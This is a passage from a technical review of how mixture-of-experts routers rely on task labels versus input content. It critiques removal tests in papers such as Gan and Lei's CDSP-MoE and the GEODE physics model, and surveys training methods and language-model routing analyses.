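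Average results can hide a minority of inputs for which the route matters a lot. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's normal choice with 32 alternative routes that used the same number of experts. For each token of a correct solution to a maths problem, they measured the probability the model gave that token under each route, then grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternative routes.

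| Average probability under alternative routes | Share of tokens | Normal route | Best route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 11.0 points |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 points |

These figures come from the last layer of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap averages only about 3 points over all tokens. It also overstates what a better router could achieve, because the researchers picked the best of 33 routes after seeing the correct token, and some routes will do well by luck. The ranks are more informative. On the hardest tokens, the normal route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, and among the best ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. So the router's choices there were about average. Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in three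 other models.

They then retrained only the last layer's router, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and slightly improved performance on competition maths problems. Bandarkar and colleagues also improved performance by changing routes alone. They steered the middle layers of three models towards experts that the models often used for the same kind of task in English, and scores in other languages rose by 1 to 2%. Steering other layers made performance worse. Researchers who run a removal test should therefore report accuracy on difficult inputs separately, and report routing for each layer.

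Even when changing the routes changes the answer, the task information in those routes may not be the cause. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) studied nine language models that judged whether a step in a solution was correct. In the eight models whose internal values they recorded, a simple classifier could predict from the router's scores whether the step was correct, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88. Replacing the scores in every MoE layer with those from another solution shifted the judgments of all nine models more than random changes of the same size did. But in only one model did it make a reliable difference whether the replacement scores came from a correct or an incorrect step.

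Their comparison is easy to adapt to tasks. The experimenter would run an input from task A twice, once with routes recorded from another task A input and once with routes from a task B input. If both replacements hurt performance equally, the model is sensitive to disrupted routes in general. If the task B routes hurt it more, the difference between the tasks' routes probably affects the answer.

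## What published removal tests have found

Gan and Lei proposed blind inference for MoE routers in December 2025 and tried it on very small image classifiers. When they removed the task ID, a standard router stopped distinguishing its tasks, while their own router still largely separated clothing from written symbols. But only their model had sometimes trained without the ID, so the experiment can't show which part of the design made the difference. In September 2026, researchers published different tests of their much larger physics model. They retrained it without the ID, gave it wrong IDs and forced tasks onto one another's routes.

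### Blind inference on three image collections

Gan and Lei used MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. They trained three models for 10 epochs, each with eight experts and about 32,000 parameters:

- The labelled baseline is a standard MoE model whose router received the task ID throughout training.
- CDSP-MoE is their own design. Its experts are parts of one shared set of parameters, and a penalty weakens connections where two experts pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Training hid the task ID on 10% of examples.
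- The unlabelled baseline is a standard MoE model that never received the task ID.

With task IDs, the labelled baseline divided work clearly among its experts, with expert 2 handling clothing. Without them, the three tasks' routing distributions became nearly identical, with a correlation of about 1.0. The router sent most inputs to experts 4 and 6 and stopped using expert 2, even for clothing.

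Without the IDs, CDSP-MoE still sent digits and characters mainly to experts 0 and 5, and clothing mainly to expert 7. The main change was that expert 0 received a moderate share of the clothing, when it had received none with the IDs. Gan and Lei suggest that this expert handles basic visual features and serves as a fallback.

In the unlabelled baseline, all three tasks relied heavily on experts 0, 6 and 7. Clothing sent 34% of its traffic to expert 0 and 20% to expert 6, while digits sent 24% and 28%. Gan and Lei count this as a failure to separate the tasks. But these four shares show that at least 10% of the digits' traffic would have to move to other experts to match clothing's distribution. The router had no task ID to read, so it must have used the images to route the two tasks differently, even though it didn't give clothing an expert of its own.

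| Model | Task ID in training | Routes without the ID | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled baseline | Always | All tasks mostly to experts 4 and 6 | 95.14% (with the ID) |
| CDSP-MoE | On 90% of examples | Digits and characters mostly to 0 and 5, clothing mostly to 7 | 94.54% |
| Unlabelled baseline | Never | All tasks share 0, 6 and 7 | 93.92% |

Gan and Lei don't report the labelled baseline's accuracy after they removed its ID, so their experiment shows that the routes collapsed but not how this affected accuracy. The three accuracies they do report are within 1.22 points of one another despite very different routing. This fits Nandakumar and colleagues' finding that a closer match between tasks and experts need not change accuracy much.

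They also report no error bars or repeated runs with different seeds, and don't say whether the accuracies come from training or test images. If they used the standard test sets of 10,000 images per task, the 0.60-point gap between the labelled baseline and CDSP-MoE has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.95 points, before allowing for differences between seeds.

### Task dropout or conflict pruning?

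Gan and Lei conclude that the penalty on conflicting updates separates the tasks. But CDSP-MoE differs from the labelled baseline in more than the penalty. It also has the shared parameters, was trained with task dropout, and may not have had the load-balancing loss, which Gan and Lei mention only for the two baselines.

Another problem with the comparison to the unlabelled baseline is that CDSP-MoE received the correct task ID on 90% of its training examples. Its router may have learned from those labels which tasks to keep apart, and from the remaining examples how to recognise the same tasks from the images. So the result doesn't show that the division of labour emerged without task labels.

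Task dropout alone could explain much of CDSP-MoE's advantage, even at a rate of 10%. If the training sets had the standard 60,000 images per task, each image appeared without its task ID about once over the ten epochs, which makes about 180,000 examples without IDs. The earlier two-task derivation suggests that such examples could supply about 90% of the gradient to an untrained content weight once the ID alone gives a margin of 5. At that margin, an example with its ID contributes a gradient of only 0.002 to the weight, while one without its ID contributes 0.15.

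The most important missing control is a standard MoE model with the same 10% task dropout.

| | ID always present in training | ID hidden on 10% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | Routes collapse without the ID | Not tested |
| CDSP-MoE | Not tested | Routes mostly hold without the ID |

If the standard model with task dropout also routed clothing separately, passing this test would not require the new architecture. If its routes collapsed, something in CDSP-MoE other than task dropout must have helped, and testing CDSP-MoE without the conflict penalty would show whether it was the penalty.

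Gan and Lei also describe their settings inconsistently. In the method section they recommend a high masking rate, such as one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training, but in both the experimental section and the list of settings they give 0.1. At a rate of 0.9, the model would have seen the ID on only a tenth of its examples, which would make its routing depend much less on the ID.

Gan and Lei are also inconsistent about how many of the 256 shared dimensions each expert gets. Their formula gives 90, whereas their list of settings gives 32. With 32 and the starting values in the method section, each expert would begin with a separate block of dimensions. Experts that share no dimensions have a conflict score of zero by definition, so the penalty would have no effect at first. They report that training pruned about 30% of the connections, which suggests that the penalty did take effect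 at some point, so the 32 may be a mistake.

The unfamiliar zero vector may also have contributed to the labelled baseline's collapse. *SAMoRA* (2026), which adds small trainable experts to a language model, reports a collapse on unfamiliar inputs with no label removed. Its researchers tested an ordinary neural-network router on a benchmark of academic subjects that was absent from training, and the router sent most inputs to expert 5 whatever the subject. Gan and Lei's test would be more convincing if the baseline also collapsed when they replaced the ID with the average of the three task vectors.

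### Was the grouping semantic?

Gan and Lei describe CDSP-MoE's routing as semantic because it grouped two kinds of written symbol and kept them apart from objects. But a router could produce the same grouping from brightness alone, since all three collections show light shapes on a black background and clothing fills much more of the picture than a digit does.

*Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports mean pixel values of 0.1307 for MNIST and 0.2860 for Fashion-MNIST, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A commonly used figure for KMNIST is about 0.19, which is below the midpoint of 0.208, so average brightness groups the characters with the digits, just as meaning does. But the margin is small and brightness varies from image to image, so a router that used only brightness would send many images to the wrong group.

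Brightness could also explain how the routing changed during training. After epoch 2, CDSP-MoE grouped the characters with the clothing, and by epoch 9 it grouped them with the digits. Gan and Lei interpret this as a shift from grouping by visual complexity to grouping by meaning. However, they also describe the digits as sparse, the characters as having a high density of strokes, and the clothing as dense. If a router ordered the tasks this way and split them at a single threshold, the characters could fall on either side, so moving the threshold would change one grouping into the other without the router learning anything about symbols.

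Even the final grouping is limited evidence, because a router that paired two of the three tasks at random would produce the expected grouping a third of the time.

CDSP-MoE's router could still use brightness to distinguish the tasks, even though it applies LayerNorm to the content first. If the router received raw pixels, LayerNorm would give every image the same average brightness, but a black pixel would become −mean/standard deviation, which depends on how bright the rest of the image was. Using the mean and standard deviation of each whole collection as a rough guide, that value is −0.1307/0.3081 = −0.42 for digits and −0.2860/0.3530 = −0.81 for clothing, so a corner pixel that is black in almost every image would still help to distinguish the tasks. If the router instead received features computed by an earlier layer, LayerNorm would equalise their mean and spread, but information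 about brightness could remain in the pattern among them.

Per-task normalisation could also be a problem here. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* normalises MNIST and Fashion-MNIST separately before combining them, so every black pixel is −0.42 in MNIST and −0.81 in Fashion-MNIST. Gan and Lei don't state how they normalised their images.

A direct check would be to change the brightness and see whether the routes change. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for Fashion-MNIST that adds a random constant to every pixel in an image and keeps the results between 0 and 1. Another check would use images in which meaning and appearance conflict, such as thin outlines of clothing and thick digits. If the outlines went to the symbol experts, the router would be responding to strokes or density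 rather than to whether the image shows a symbol.

Gan and Lei's results are compatible with routing by strokes or by typical brightness. Routing by strokes could still be content routing, since the same stroke detectors may help with both digits and characters, but routing by typical brightness would not be, because a slightly darker photograph of a shirt still needs the clothing expert.

### A physics model with a task ID

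*A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* presents GEODE, a model with 190.6 million parameters that predicts physical quantities across a surface or region. It trained on three tasks:

- Cavity flow: predicting the velocity and pressure of a fluid in a box from the past movement of its lid.
- Radiation dose: predicting cosmic-ray doses around the world from 12 monitoring stations.
- Metal stress: predicting the stresses in a metal specimen from how it has been stretched and compressed.

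GEODE has three layers of eight experts. In each layer, the router receives a compressed version of the current data together with 16 numbers that represent the task ID. It passes both through a network with several layers, so, unlike Gan and Lei's router, it can use the same feature differently for different tasks. All the experts run on every input, and the router sets each one's weight.

With the task ID, the three tasks relied most on experts 3, 6 and 8 respectively in the first layer, but they all relied on the same experts in the second and third layers. When the researchers trained a new version without the task ID, all three tasks shared the same dominant expert in every layer.

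The table gives the median error relative to the size of the true values. The wrong-ID tests used a separate evaluation, in which the errors with the correct ID were 0.753%, 0.074% and 0.320%.

| Version or test | Cavity flow | Radiation dose | Metal stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the ID, range over three seeds | 0.755–2.87% | 0.031–0.134% | 0.39–0.42% |
| Trained without the ID | 4.33% | 0.104% | 0.331% |
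| Trained with the ID but only one expert per layer | 4.75% | 0.102% | 0.379% |
| Original model, given a wrong ID | 64.0% or 82.8% | 0.396% or 0.561% | 13.0% or 16.0% |
| Original model, forced onto its own main route | 0.722% | 0.441% | 1.44% |
| Original model, forced onto another training task's route | 71.3% or 88.3% | 1.41% or 1.54% | 16.1% or 21.8% |
| Always predicting the training average | 59.80% | 1.79% | 20.13% |

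Training without the ID clearly raised the error only for cavity flow, where it was 1.5 times that of the worst of the three labelled runs. Even that result comes from a single run, and the researchers call it indicative. For radiation dose, the error fell within the range of the labelled runs, and for metal stress it was slightly lower than in any of them. The choice of seed matters a great deal because the main model happened to be the best of the three labelled runs on cavity flow and radiation dose. Compared with that model alone, removing the ID would seem to have more than tripled the error on radiation dose.

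Without the ID, GEODE performed much like the version with a single expert in each layer. This makes sense if all the tasks were using the same experts. The result doesn't show that the tasks need separate experts, since metal stress did well in both versions.

The original model, by contrast, depended heavily on the task ID. Given the wrong ID, it predicted cavity flow less accurately than predicting the average would. The damage was similar when the researchers kept the correct ID but forced cavity flow onto another task's route, which suggests that the wrong ID did much of its harm through the router. For radiation dose, a forced route was more harmful than a wrong ID. Part of that harm came from using only one expert per layer, since even forcing the task onto its own main route raised its error from 0.031% to 0.441%.

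The differences between the forced routes are also evidence that the experts had learned different things. When the researchers replaced the trained experts with random ones of the same overall size, every route performed badly and the differences were small.

Another test suggests that variation within a task had little influence on the router. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the normalised inputs multiplied the median error for cavity flow by 2.46. Across the noise tests, the routing weights changed by at most 0.0006 in total, and the dominant experts stayed the same. But the noise was small compared with the differences between tasks, so this doesn't show that the router ignored the data altogether.

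### What the GEODE tests leave out

The researchers never ran the trained model with its task ID blanked, so none of these tests is blind inference, and they don't show what the existing router would do with a missing ID. The researchers also report only errors for the wrong-ID test, so it isn't certain that the router switched to the wrong task's experts.

Retraining without the task ID still left information about the task's identity in the input. The three tasks' inputs contain 90, 84 and 101 numbers, and GEODE pads the shorter ones with zeros to a length of 101. A simple linear classifier could identify the task from the padded input 89% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and a rule that checked where the padding begins would almost never be wrong. The version without the ID could therefore have learned to route by padding, which would not show whether it can use the physical data.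 However, its tasks shared their dominant experts, so it did not use padding to give each task a separate main route.

The distinct routes in the original model may also reflect its training objective, which includes a term that rewards the router for giving different tasks different routing distributions. In an earlier version of GEODE, the tasks shared one first-layer expert until the researchers added this term. The term alone slightly reduced the error on cavity flow (2.24% to 2.13%) and increased it on metal stress (0.37% to 0.45%). The errors fell to 1.09% and 0.35% when the researchers also rewarded the router for concentrating its weight on fewer experts.

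With a task ID, the router can easily earn the reward for separation by giving each ID its own expert, whether or not the tasks benefit. The researchers don't state whether the version without the ID kept this reward. If it didn't, the shared routes might be due to the missing reward rather than the missing ID.

Relying on the ID is acceptable in GEODE's intended use, where a user always supplies it. The researchers acknowledge that the model would have to infer the task when nobody knows which one applies. The wrong-ID results also show that supplying the wrong ID could be serious, because the model would still return a complete prediction, which for cavity flow could be less accurate than the average of the training data.

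### Removing other router inputs

In *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the router of an agent that performs multi-step tasks receives information about the goal and the agent's previous actions. The success rates below are averages over three seeds.

| Router's inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Goal and previous actions | 93.8% |
| Previous actions, without the goal | 90.5% |
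| Goal, without previous actions | 89.2% |
| Neither | 86.8% |
| No router, one shared expert | 88.3% |

Removing the goal lowered the success rate by 3.3 points, and removing the previous actions lowered it by 4.6. Removing both lowered it by 7.0, not much less than the sum of 7.9, so neither input could do much to replace the other. With both removed, the agent did worse than one with no router. Like a task label, the goal identifies what the agent is trying to do, but it is also relevant to choosing the next action, so a router that uses it isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Success rates alone can't show how the router's choices of expert changed.

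When a learned router that made one choice per example replaced the task label in Ali and colleagues' video model, the model lost only 0.8 points. However, the router could still use the user's question, which usually reveals the task.

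## Training routers that work without the identifier

If every training example comes with a correct task label, a router can rely on the label and may learn little from the content. The simplest remedy is to hide the label on some examples during training. Other methods change the experts, train the router without the task loss, or use the input to infer the missing label. Removing the label is a less informative test if the router was already trained with labels missing, so each method also needs a test under conditions that weren't in its training.

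### Hiding the label during training

Task dropout multiplies the task vector by a random number $m$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. In the notation used earlier, the scores in Gan and Lei's router become

$$h = W_x\,\text{LayerNorm}(x) + m\,W_t\,e(t), \qquad m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

The rest of the training step stays the same. The selected experts run, and the task error updates both the experts and the router. When $m$ is 0, that example doesn't update the router's weights on the label, so only the weights on the content can improve its routing.

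In a transformer, the designer should draw the mask $m$ once for each input and use it for all of that input's tokens and layers. Otherwise, attention could pass the task identity from tokens that still have the label to the other tokens. If the experts also receive the label, the designer must hide that copy during training too.

Even a low rate can have a large effect. Suppose a model has two equally common tasks and its router already relies on the label, so that labelled examples have an average loss of 0.05. Without the label, the router gives each of the two experts a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If training hides 10% of the labels, those examples' share of the total loss is

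$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.693}{0.1 \times 0.693 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.61$$

Their share is only 10% at the start of training, when every example has a loss of 0.693, and it rises as the router learns to use the label.

| Labels hidden | Share of total loss at the start | Share once labelled examples have a loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% |

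The effect on the gradient is similar. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of about 3. At that margin, in the earlier two-task derivation, the 10% of examples with hidden labels would supply about 54% of the gradient on an untrained content weight. With task dropout, that weight eventually approaches 0.6, the value it would reach without any labels, instead of levelling off near 0.3. This happens at any dropout rate above zero, but more slowly at lower rates.

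Task dropout needs no new components, but it can waste training where the content doesn't identify the task. If the model has to either add or multiply the same pairs of numbers, the loss stays high on examples with the label hidden, however long training lasts. The router also sends some of these problems to the wrong expert, which pulls both experts towards a compromise between the two answers. A high dropout rate also leaves fewer examples for learning to use the label, which matters if the label will usually be available.

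A router trained this way should pass blind inference wherever the content is sufficient. But if the test uses the same zero vector as training, it only checks whether what the router learned in training carries over to new inputs. That is useful if the deployed system will send zeros for missing labels, but it doesn't show what happens when a label is wrong. Every label in training was correct, so the label's weight can keep growing, and the router will probably follow the label in a swap test.

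The router needs to be trained with some wrong labels to resist them. With two tasks and 10% of labels wrong at random, the label should add ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the difference between the scores, so stronger evidence from the content can outweigh it. But the swap test would then also match a training condition, so the experimenter would need a different check, such as giving one task's images the brightness of another's.

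Another option is to use labels only as training targets, as Nandakumar and colleagues did with their routing loss. The loss typically made their models slightly more accurate when there were more experts. A router trained this way automatically passes blind inference because it never receives the label as input. However, the loss rewards the router for using any cue that identifies the task, including a template, so the informative test is to swap templates between tasks.

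### Pruning connections where experts conflict

Gan and Lei combined task dropout with gradient-conflict pruning, which changes the experts. Their model has a shared pool of 256 hidden units, initially divided into one block for each of eight experts. A sigmoid function converts an adjustable number $A_{ij}$ into the strength, between 0 and 1, of expert $i$'s connection to the block that began as expert $j$'s. $A_{ii}$ starts at 4, which gives each expert a connection of strength 0.98 to its own block. The other values start near 0, which gives strengths of about 0.5. Each expert then uses the units it connects to most strongly.

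Two experts that use the same units may need to change them in opposite ways. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two experts' gradients on the units they share, the conflict score is

$$C_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; -\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)$$

Suppose the gradients are (1, 2) and (−2, −1). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so the conflict score is 0.8. If they were (1, 2) and (2, 1), the similarity would be +0.8 and the score would be zero.

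Training adds $\lambda A_{ij} C_{ij}$ to the loss, which lowers $A_{ij}$ at a rate proportional to the conflict. With Gan and Lei's λ of 10 and learning rate of 0.05, a conflict of 0.8 would lower $A_{ij}$ by 0.05 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.4 in each step of ordinary gradient descent. Six such steps would take $A_{ij}$ from 0 to −2.4. The connection's strength would then be 0.08, below the 0.1 threshold at which Gan and Lei count it as pruned. The actual speed differs because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each step. A much weaker penalty pulls every $A_{ij}$ back towards zero, which lets a pruned connection recover if the conflict ends.

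The method stores each expert's gradients from one step to use in the next, which takes extra memory. Their model was less accurate than the labelled baseline early in training, and by the end only four of its eight experts had strong connections to their own blocks. Gan and Lei interpret this as the model finding the smallest set of experts it needs, but in a larger model it could also mean wasted capacity. Some pruning may also be accidental. They note that unrelated gradients point in opposing directions half the time, although such conflicts are usually weak when there are many parameters.

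Pruning doesn't directly train the router to stop using the label, because the penalty changes the connections between experts and hidden units, not the router's weights. If pruning makes the experts more distinct, a lookup table from labels to experts may even become more useful. So there is no clear reason to expect a model trained with pruning alone to pass blind inference, and Gan and Lei didn't test one.

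A more direct test of pruning is to force each task through another task's experts, in models trained with and without the penalty. If pruning makes the experts more specialised, using the wrong experts should reduce performance more in the pruned model.

### Fitting the router to the inputs alone

Hua, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Input Domain Aware MoE*, separate the router's training from the task loss altogether. They wanted to balance the load in models that answer questions about images without making the choice of expert less decisive. Their router groups similar tokens as follows:

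1. A small network called an autoencoder compresses each token's vector to 32 numbers. It learns by reconstructing the original vector from them.
2. A Gaussian mixture describes where the compressed vectors lie. Each expert has 16 bell-shaped clusters, and training adjusts their centres, spreads and weights to make the observed vectors as probable as possible.
3. For each token, the layer calculates the probability that it came from each cluster and selects the expert that has the most probable one.
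4. A second mixture, trained separately, selects the second expert. The layer then weights the two experts' outputs according to the two probabilities.

For a compressed vector $z$, the probability of cluster $c$ is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{c'}\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_{c'},\Sigma_{c'})}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the cluster's weight, $\mu_c$ its centre and $\Sigma_c$ its spread. As a one-dimensional example, take two equally common clusters with centres 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A token at 1 has a 98% probability of belonging to the first cluster. How well that cluster's expert would answer the question plays no part in the calculation.

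Hua and colleagues compared this router with a model without experts and five other MoE designs, all built on the same 1.6-billion-parameter language model. Their router scored highest on seven of eight benchmarks. Its largest gain over the standard router was on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, from 36.2 to 43.1. On GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday images, it came last with 58.3, while the others scored between 60.2 and 61.1.

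The load was also fairly even without a balancing penalty. The standard deviation of the experts' loads was 14% of the mean, compared with 13% for the standard router with a penalty and 43% for a method that adjusts biases instead.

Hua and colleagues give no error bars and took the standard router's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it. The number of clusters per expert also needs tuning, since doubling it to 32 reduced the VizWiz score to 36.2 and removed the whole gain over the standard router.

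When a router is trained on the task loss, fitting the task label can leave little gradient for learning from the content. Training the router separately avoids this, but it also removes any pressure to prefer relevant features. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction. If brightness varies much more than stroke shape, it may keep brightness and discard shape, and the mixture would then group images by brightness. If a designer appended a large task vector to the tokens, the clusters could match the task labels.

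Hua and colleagues' router has no separate task ID, so blind inference would remove nothing. Useful tests would swap templates between tasks, or transfer a suspected cue such as image compression, and check whether the routes change accordingly. Earlier layers learn from the task loss and mix the question with the image, so the token's vector may also carry task information that affects routing.

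### Inferring the missing label

*iGSP* keeps a separate router for each task and chooses between them automatically. For each task, it passes a batch of images and the names of all the candidate classes through the frozen encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It averages the image vectors and the text vectors separately, joins the two averages and stores the result.

When a query arrives without a task ID, the system builds a vector for it in the same way and measures its Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) to each stored vector. If the smallest distance is at most 10, the system activates the router for that task. Otherwise, it bypasses the task-specific routers and uses the original CLIP model.

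Suppose the stored vectors are (0, 0) for task A and (6, 4) for task B. A query at (1, 2) is 3 from A and 7 from B, so A's router runs. A query at (20, 1) is 21 from A and 17 from B, so the system uses the original model.

In tests, *iGSP* learned 11 image collections one after another. In one order, its average accuracy after the last task was 86.7%, compared with 86.2% for the next-best method. Its accuracy on collections it had not yet learned averaged 69.9%, compared with 69.4% for the original model, so adding the new routers did not reduce its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

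The lookup requires little computation and no extra training, but someone has to choose the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed threshold may be less reliable when the type of data changes. Two batches from the same collection were 1.7 to 7.0 apart, but a single image will usually be farther from the average than a batch is.

The class names may also make the lookup easier than it appears. A list of aircraft models identifies the aircraft task whatever the picture shows. The lookup would be harder if several tasks shared the same class names, or if each task used different classes from one image collection. The researchers tested the second case with one router for all the tasks, so those results don't show how well the lookup would work.

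This method restores the label that the system needs to select a router. Each router can use content to choose experts within its task, but it cannot correct a mistaken choice of task. If an aircraft photograph goes to the flower router, it will choose experts as it would for a flower task.

If the lookup is accurate, the complete system should pass blind inference because it supplies its own label. Passing does not show whether the routers could work without a label. The experimenter should therefore also replace the inferred label with a wrong one, and separately test the lookup on images with a neutral or misleading list of class names. A good lookup may be enough for a designer, but the system will still depend on it.

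### When only the mix of tasks is known

Sometimes a system has information about which tasks a user tends to have but no label for the task a particular input belongs to. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* studied this case in federated learning, where several clients, such as hospitals, train on their own data and share model updates with a server. A client may have data from several tasks in unknown proportions.

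In one experiment, the researchers used three language tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question, classifying the sentiment of a review, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They created nine clients, of which three had one task each, three had two, and three had all three. They froze one trained expert per task and compared ways of weighting the experts. The table gives the average validation loss. Each task has two possible answers, so assigning them equal probabilities would give a loss of 0.693.

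| Tasks per client | Equal weights | Client's true task proportions | Weights chosen for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.672 | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Two | 0.684 | 0.625 | 0.497 |
| Three | 0.691 | 0.679 | 0.554 |

When a client had only one task, knowing the proportions was nearly as good as routing each input, because the proportions identified the task. For clients with three tasks, it was barely better than guessing.

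A fixed mixture treats every input alike. Suppose half of a client's inputs need an expert whose single parameter is 0 and half need one whose parameter is 2. Weighting the experts equally gives a parameter of 1, which is off by 1 for every input. The researchers proved that, for squared error in a simplified model, the true proportions give the best fixed combination. A router has to respond to the input to do better.

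The proportions can still guide training. The researchers penalised routers whose average use of the experts departed from a target, which was either the client's true proportions or equal use. With the experts frozen, the true proportions brought average use much closer to the client's mix than equal use did, but the loss was almost the same (0.511 against 0.509). In a larger experiment with six tasks, where the experts also trained, accuracy was 82.65% with a target based on each client's estimated mix, 81.35% with no target and 80.85% with equal use.

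Forcing a router to use its experts equally can prevent correct routing. If 80% of a client's inputs belong to task A and 20% to task B, splitting the routing weight equally between two experts sends at least 30% of it to the wrong one.

The full method assumes that the number of tasks is known and that the server has labelled public examples of each task. Reducing these examples from 1,000 to 100 per task lowered accuracy from 82.65% to 81.27%, still above the 79.75% of the best competing method, which did not use the public examples.

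These routers take no task label as input, so removing one would again be uninformative. But each client has its own version of the model, and in the six-task experiment each client's test data had the same mix of tasks as its training data, so a router could do fairly well by favouring the client's common tasks. A better test would change the mix, or run one client's inputs through another client's model, and check whether each input still reaches the right expert.

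## Mixture-of-experts language models

Most MoE language models have no task label that an experimenter could remove. Their routers receive one vector per token, in which earlier layers have already combined the token's identity with the subject, wording, format and language of the surrounding text. The experimenter can instead change one of these properties at a time, hold the others as constant as possible, and measure how much the routing changes.

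### What the router can read

Cutting a phrase from a prompt has more effects than replacing a task vector with zeros. Removing "Translate into French:", for example, leaves the prompt without a specified task, moves the remaining tokens to earlier positions, and stops attention from mixing the removed words into those tokens' vectors. Any of these changes could change which experts the router chooses.

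The router can't use everything in a token's vector, however. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the vector into two parts at right angles to each other:

$$x = x_{\text{visible}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Only the visible part of a token's vector affects the router's scores. Suppose the rows of $W$ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The token (2, 1, 5) then gets scores of 2 and 1, and would get the same scores if its third number, which makes up the blind part, were −5. In OLMoE, a token's vector has 2,048 numbers but each router scores only 64 experts, so at most 64 independent directions can affect the scores.

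An experimenter could therefore find the direction in which two templates' vectors differ and check whether any of it lies in the part visible to the router. But a cue in the blind part can affect later routes, because the selected experts process the whole vector. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the next layer's highest-scoring expert. Classifiers given the blind part were right about 65 to 75% of the time, and those given the visible part only about 35%. A cue that the experimenter removes from the visible part of one layer may therefore reappear in the next.

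### Routing signatures

Avinash compared how OLMoE routes different kinds of prompts. For each prompt, he calculated the share of expert activations that went to each expert in each layer. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so this gives a list of 1,024 numbers, which he calls a routing signature. To compare two signatures, he computed their cosine similarity in each layer and averaged the results.

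The study used 80 prompts, 20 each for code, maths, stories and factual questions, and the model generated 32 tokens for each. Similarity averaged 0.84 for prompts in the same category and 0.62 for prompts in different categories. The simulated load-balanced router fell between the two. A simple classifier given only the signatures identified the category of 92.5% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. The categories differed least in the early layers and most around layer 13.

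The routes therefore contain a lot of information about the category, but the study doesn't show which property of the prompts the router responded to, because several properties varied together. Code prompts are about programming, but they also tend to contain words such as "function" and produce answers full of brackets. A router that responded only to such tokens could produce the same pattern as one that responded to the subject. Avinash's baselines rule out chance and load balancing as explanations, but they don't change the prompts' wording. He describes the analysis as correlational.

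### Crossing content with template

To separate content from wording, an experimenter can write each of several contents in each of several templates. Maths and medical problems, for example, could each appear both as open questions and as multiple-choice questions. The experimenter then compares three kinds of pair:

- pairs with the same content in different templates
- pairs with different content in the same template
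- pairs with the same kind of content and the same template, but different examples

The third kind shows how much routes vary when neither factor changes. Researchers can also check whether the same token takes a different route in each version by comparing tokens that both versions contain, such as the words of a problem that appears in two templates.

Suppose the router sends the following shares of tokens to expert 1:

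| | Open question | Multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Medicine | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If the experimenter had only open maths questions and multiple-choice medical questions, the shares would be 80% and 20%. This 60-point difference could come from the subject, the template or both. The full table shows that changing the subject moves the share by 40 points on average and changing the template moves it by 20.

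The subject moves each cell 20 points above or below the overall average of 50%, and the template moves it 10 points. Their squares are 400 and 100, so the subject accounts for 80% of the variance and the template for 20%.

The averages can hide an effect if the template affects the two subjects differently. Suppose the medical questions had shares of 20% when open and 40% when multiple-choice. Both templates would then average 50%, even though changing the template moves each subject's share by 20 points. This interaction between subject and template accounts for 20% of the variance in this example, and the experimenter should report it alongside the two average effects.

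The same calculation works for many experts by summing the variances over all of them. The result depends on which contents and templates the experiment includes. Two nearly identical templates would make wording seem unimportant, so the templates should be as varied as those the model will receive in use. They should also leave the task unchanged, since a router may need to respond to a change of task.

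*Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) used a crossed design to test an MoE model that turns random noise into an image described by a written prompt. The researchers ran each of 16 prompts with the same eight noise samples. The prompt accounted for 56.6% of the variance in routing, the noise for 4.0%, and their interaction for 39.4%, so the prompt's effect depended heavily on the noise it was paired with. The prompts differed in both content and wording, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two.

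### Partly crossed comparisons of language models

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, came close to a crossed comparison of subject and format. They studied six models on general conversation, maths, medical and Chinese-language texts, each in open-ended and multiple-choice versions, and on open-ended code.

The researchers scored the importance of each neuron, a small unit inside an expert, by combining the strength of its output with the weight that the router gave its expert. For each group of texts, they selected the highest-scoring 1 to 12.5% of neurons in each layer, then measured how much the selections for different groups overlapped. The table shows averages over the six models and four selection sizes. Random selections would overlap by about 6%.

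| What the two sets of texts have in common | Overlap, open-ended | Overlap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and format | 61% | 67% |
| Format only | 15% | 21% |
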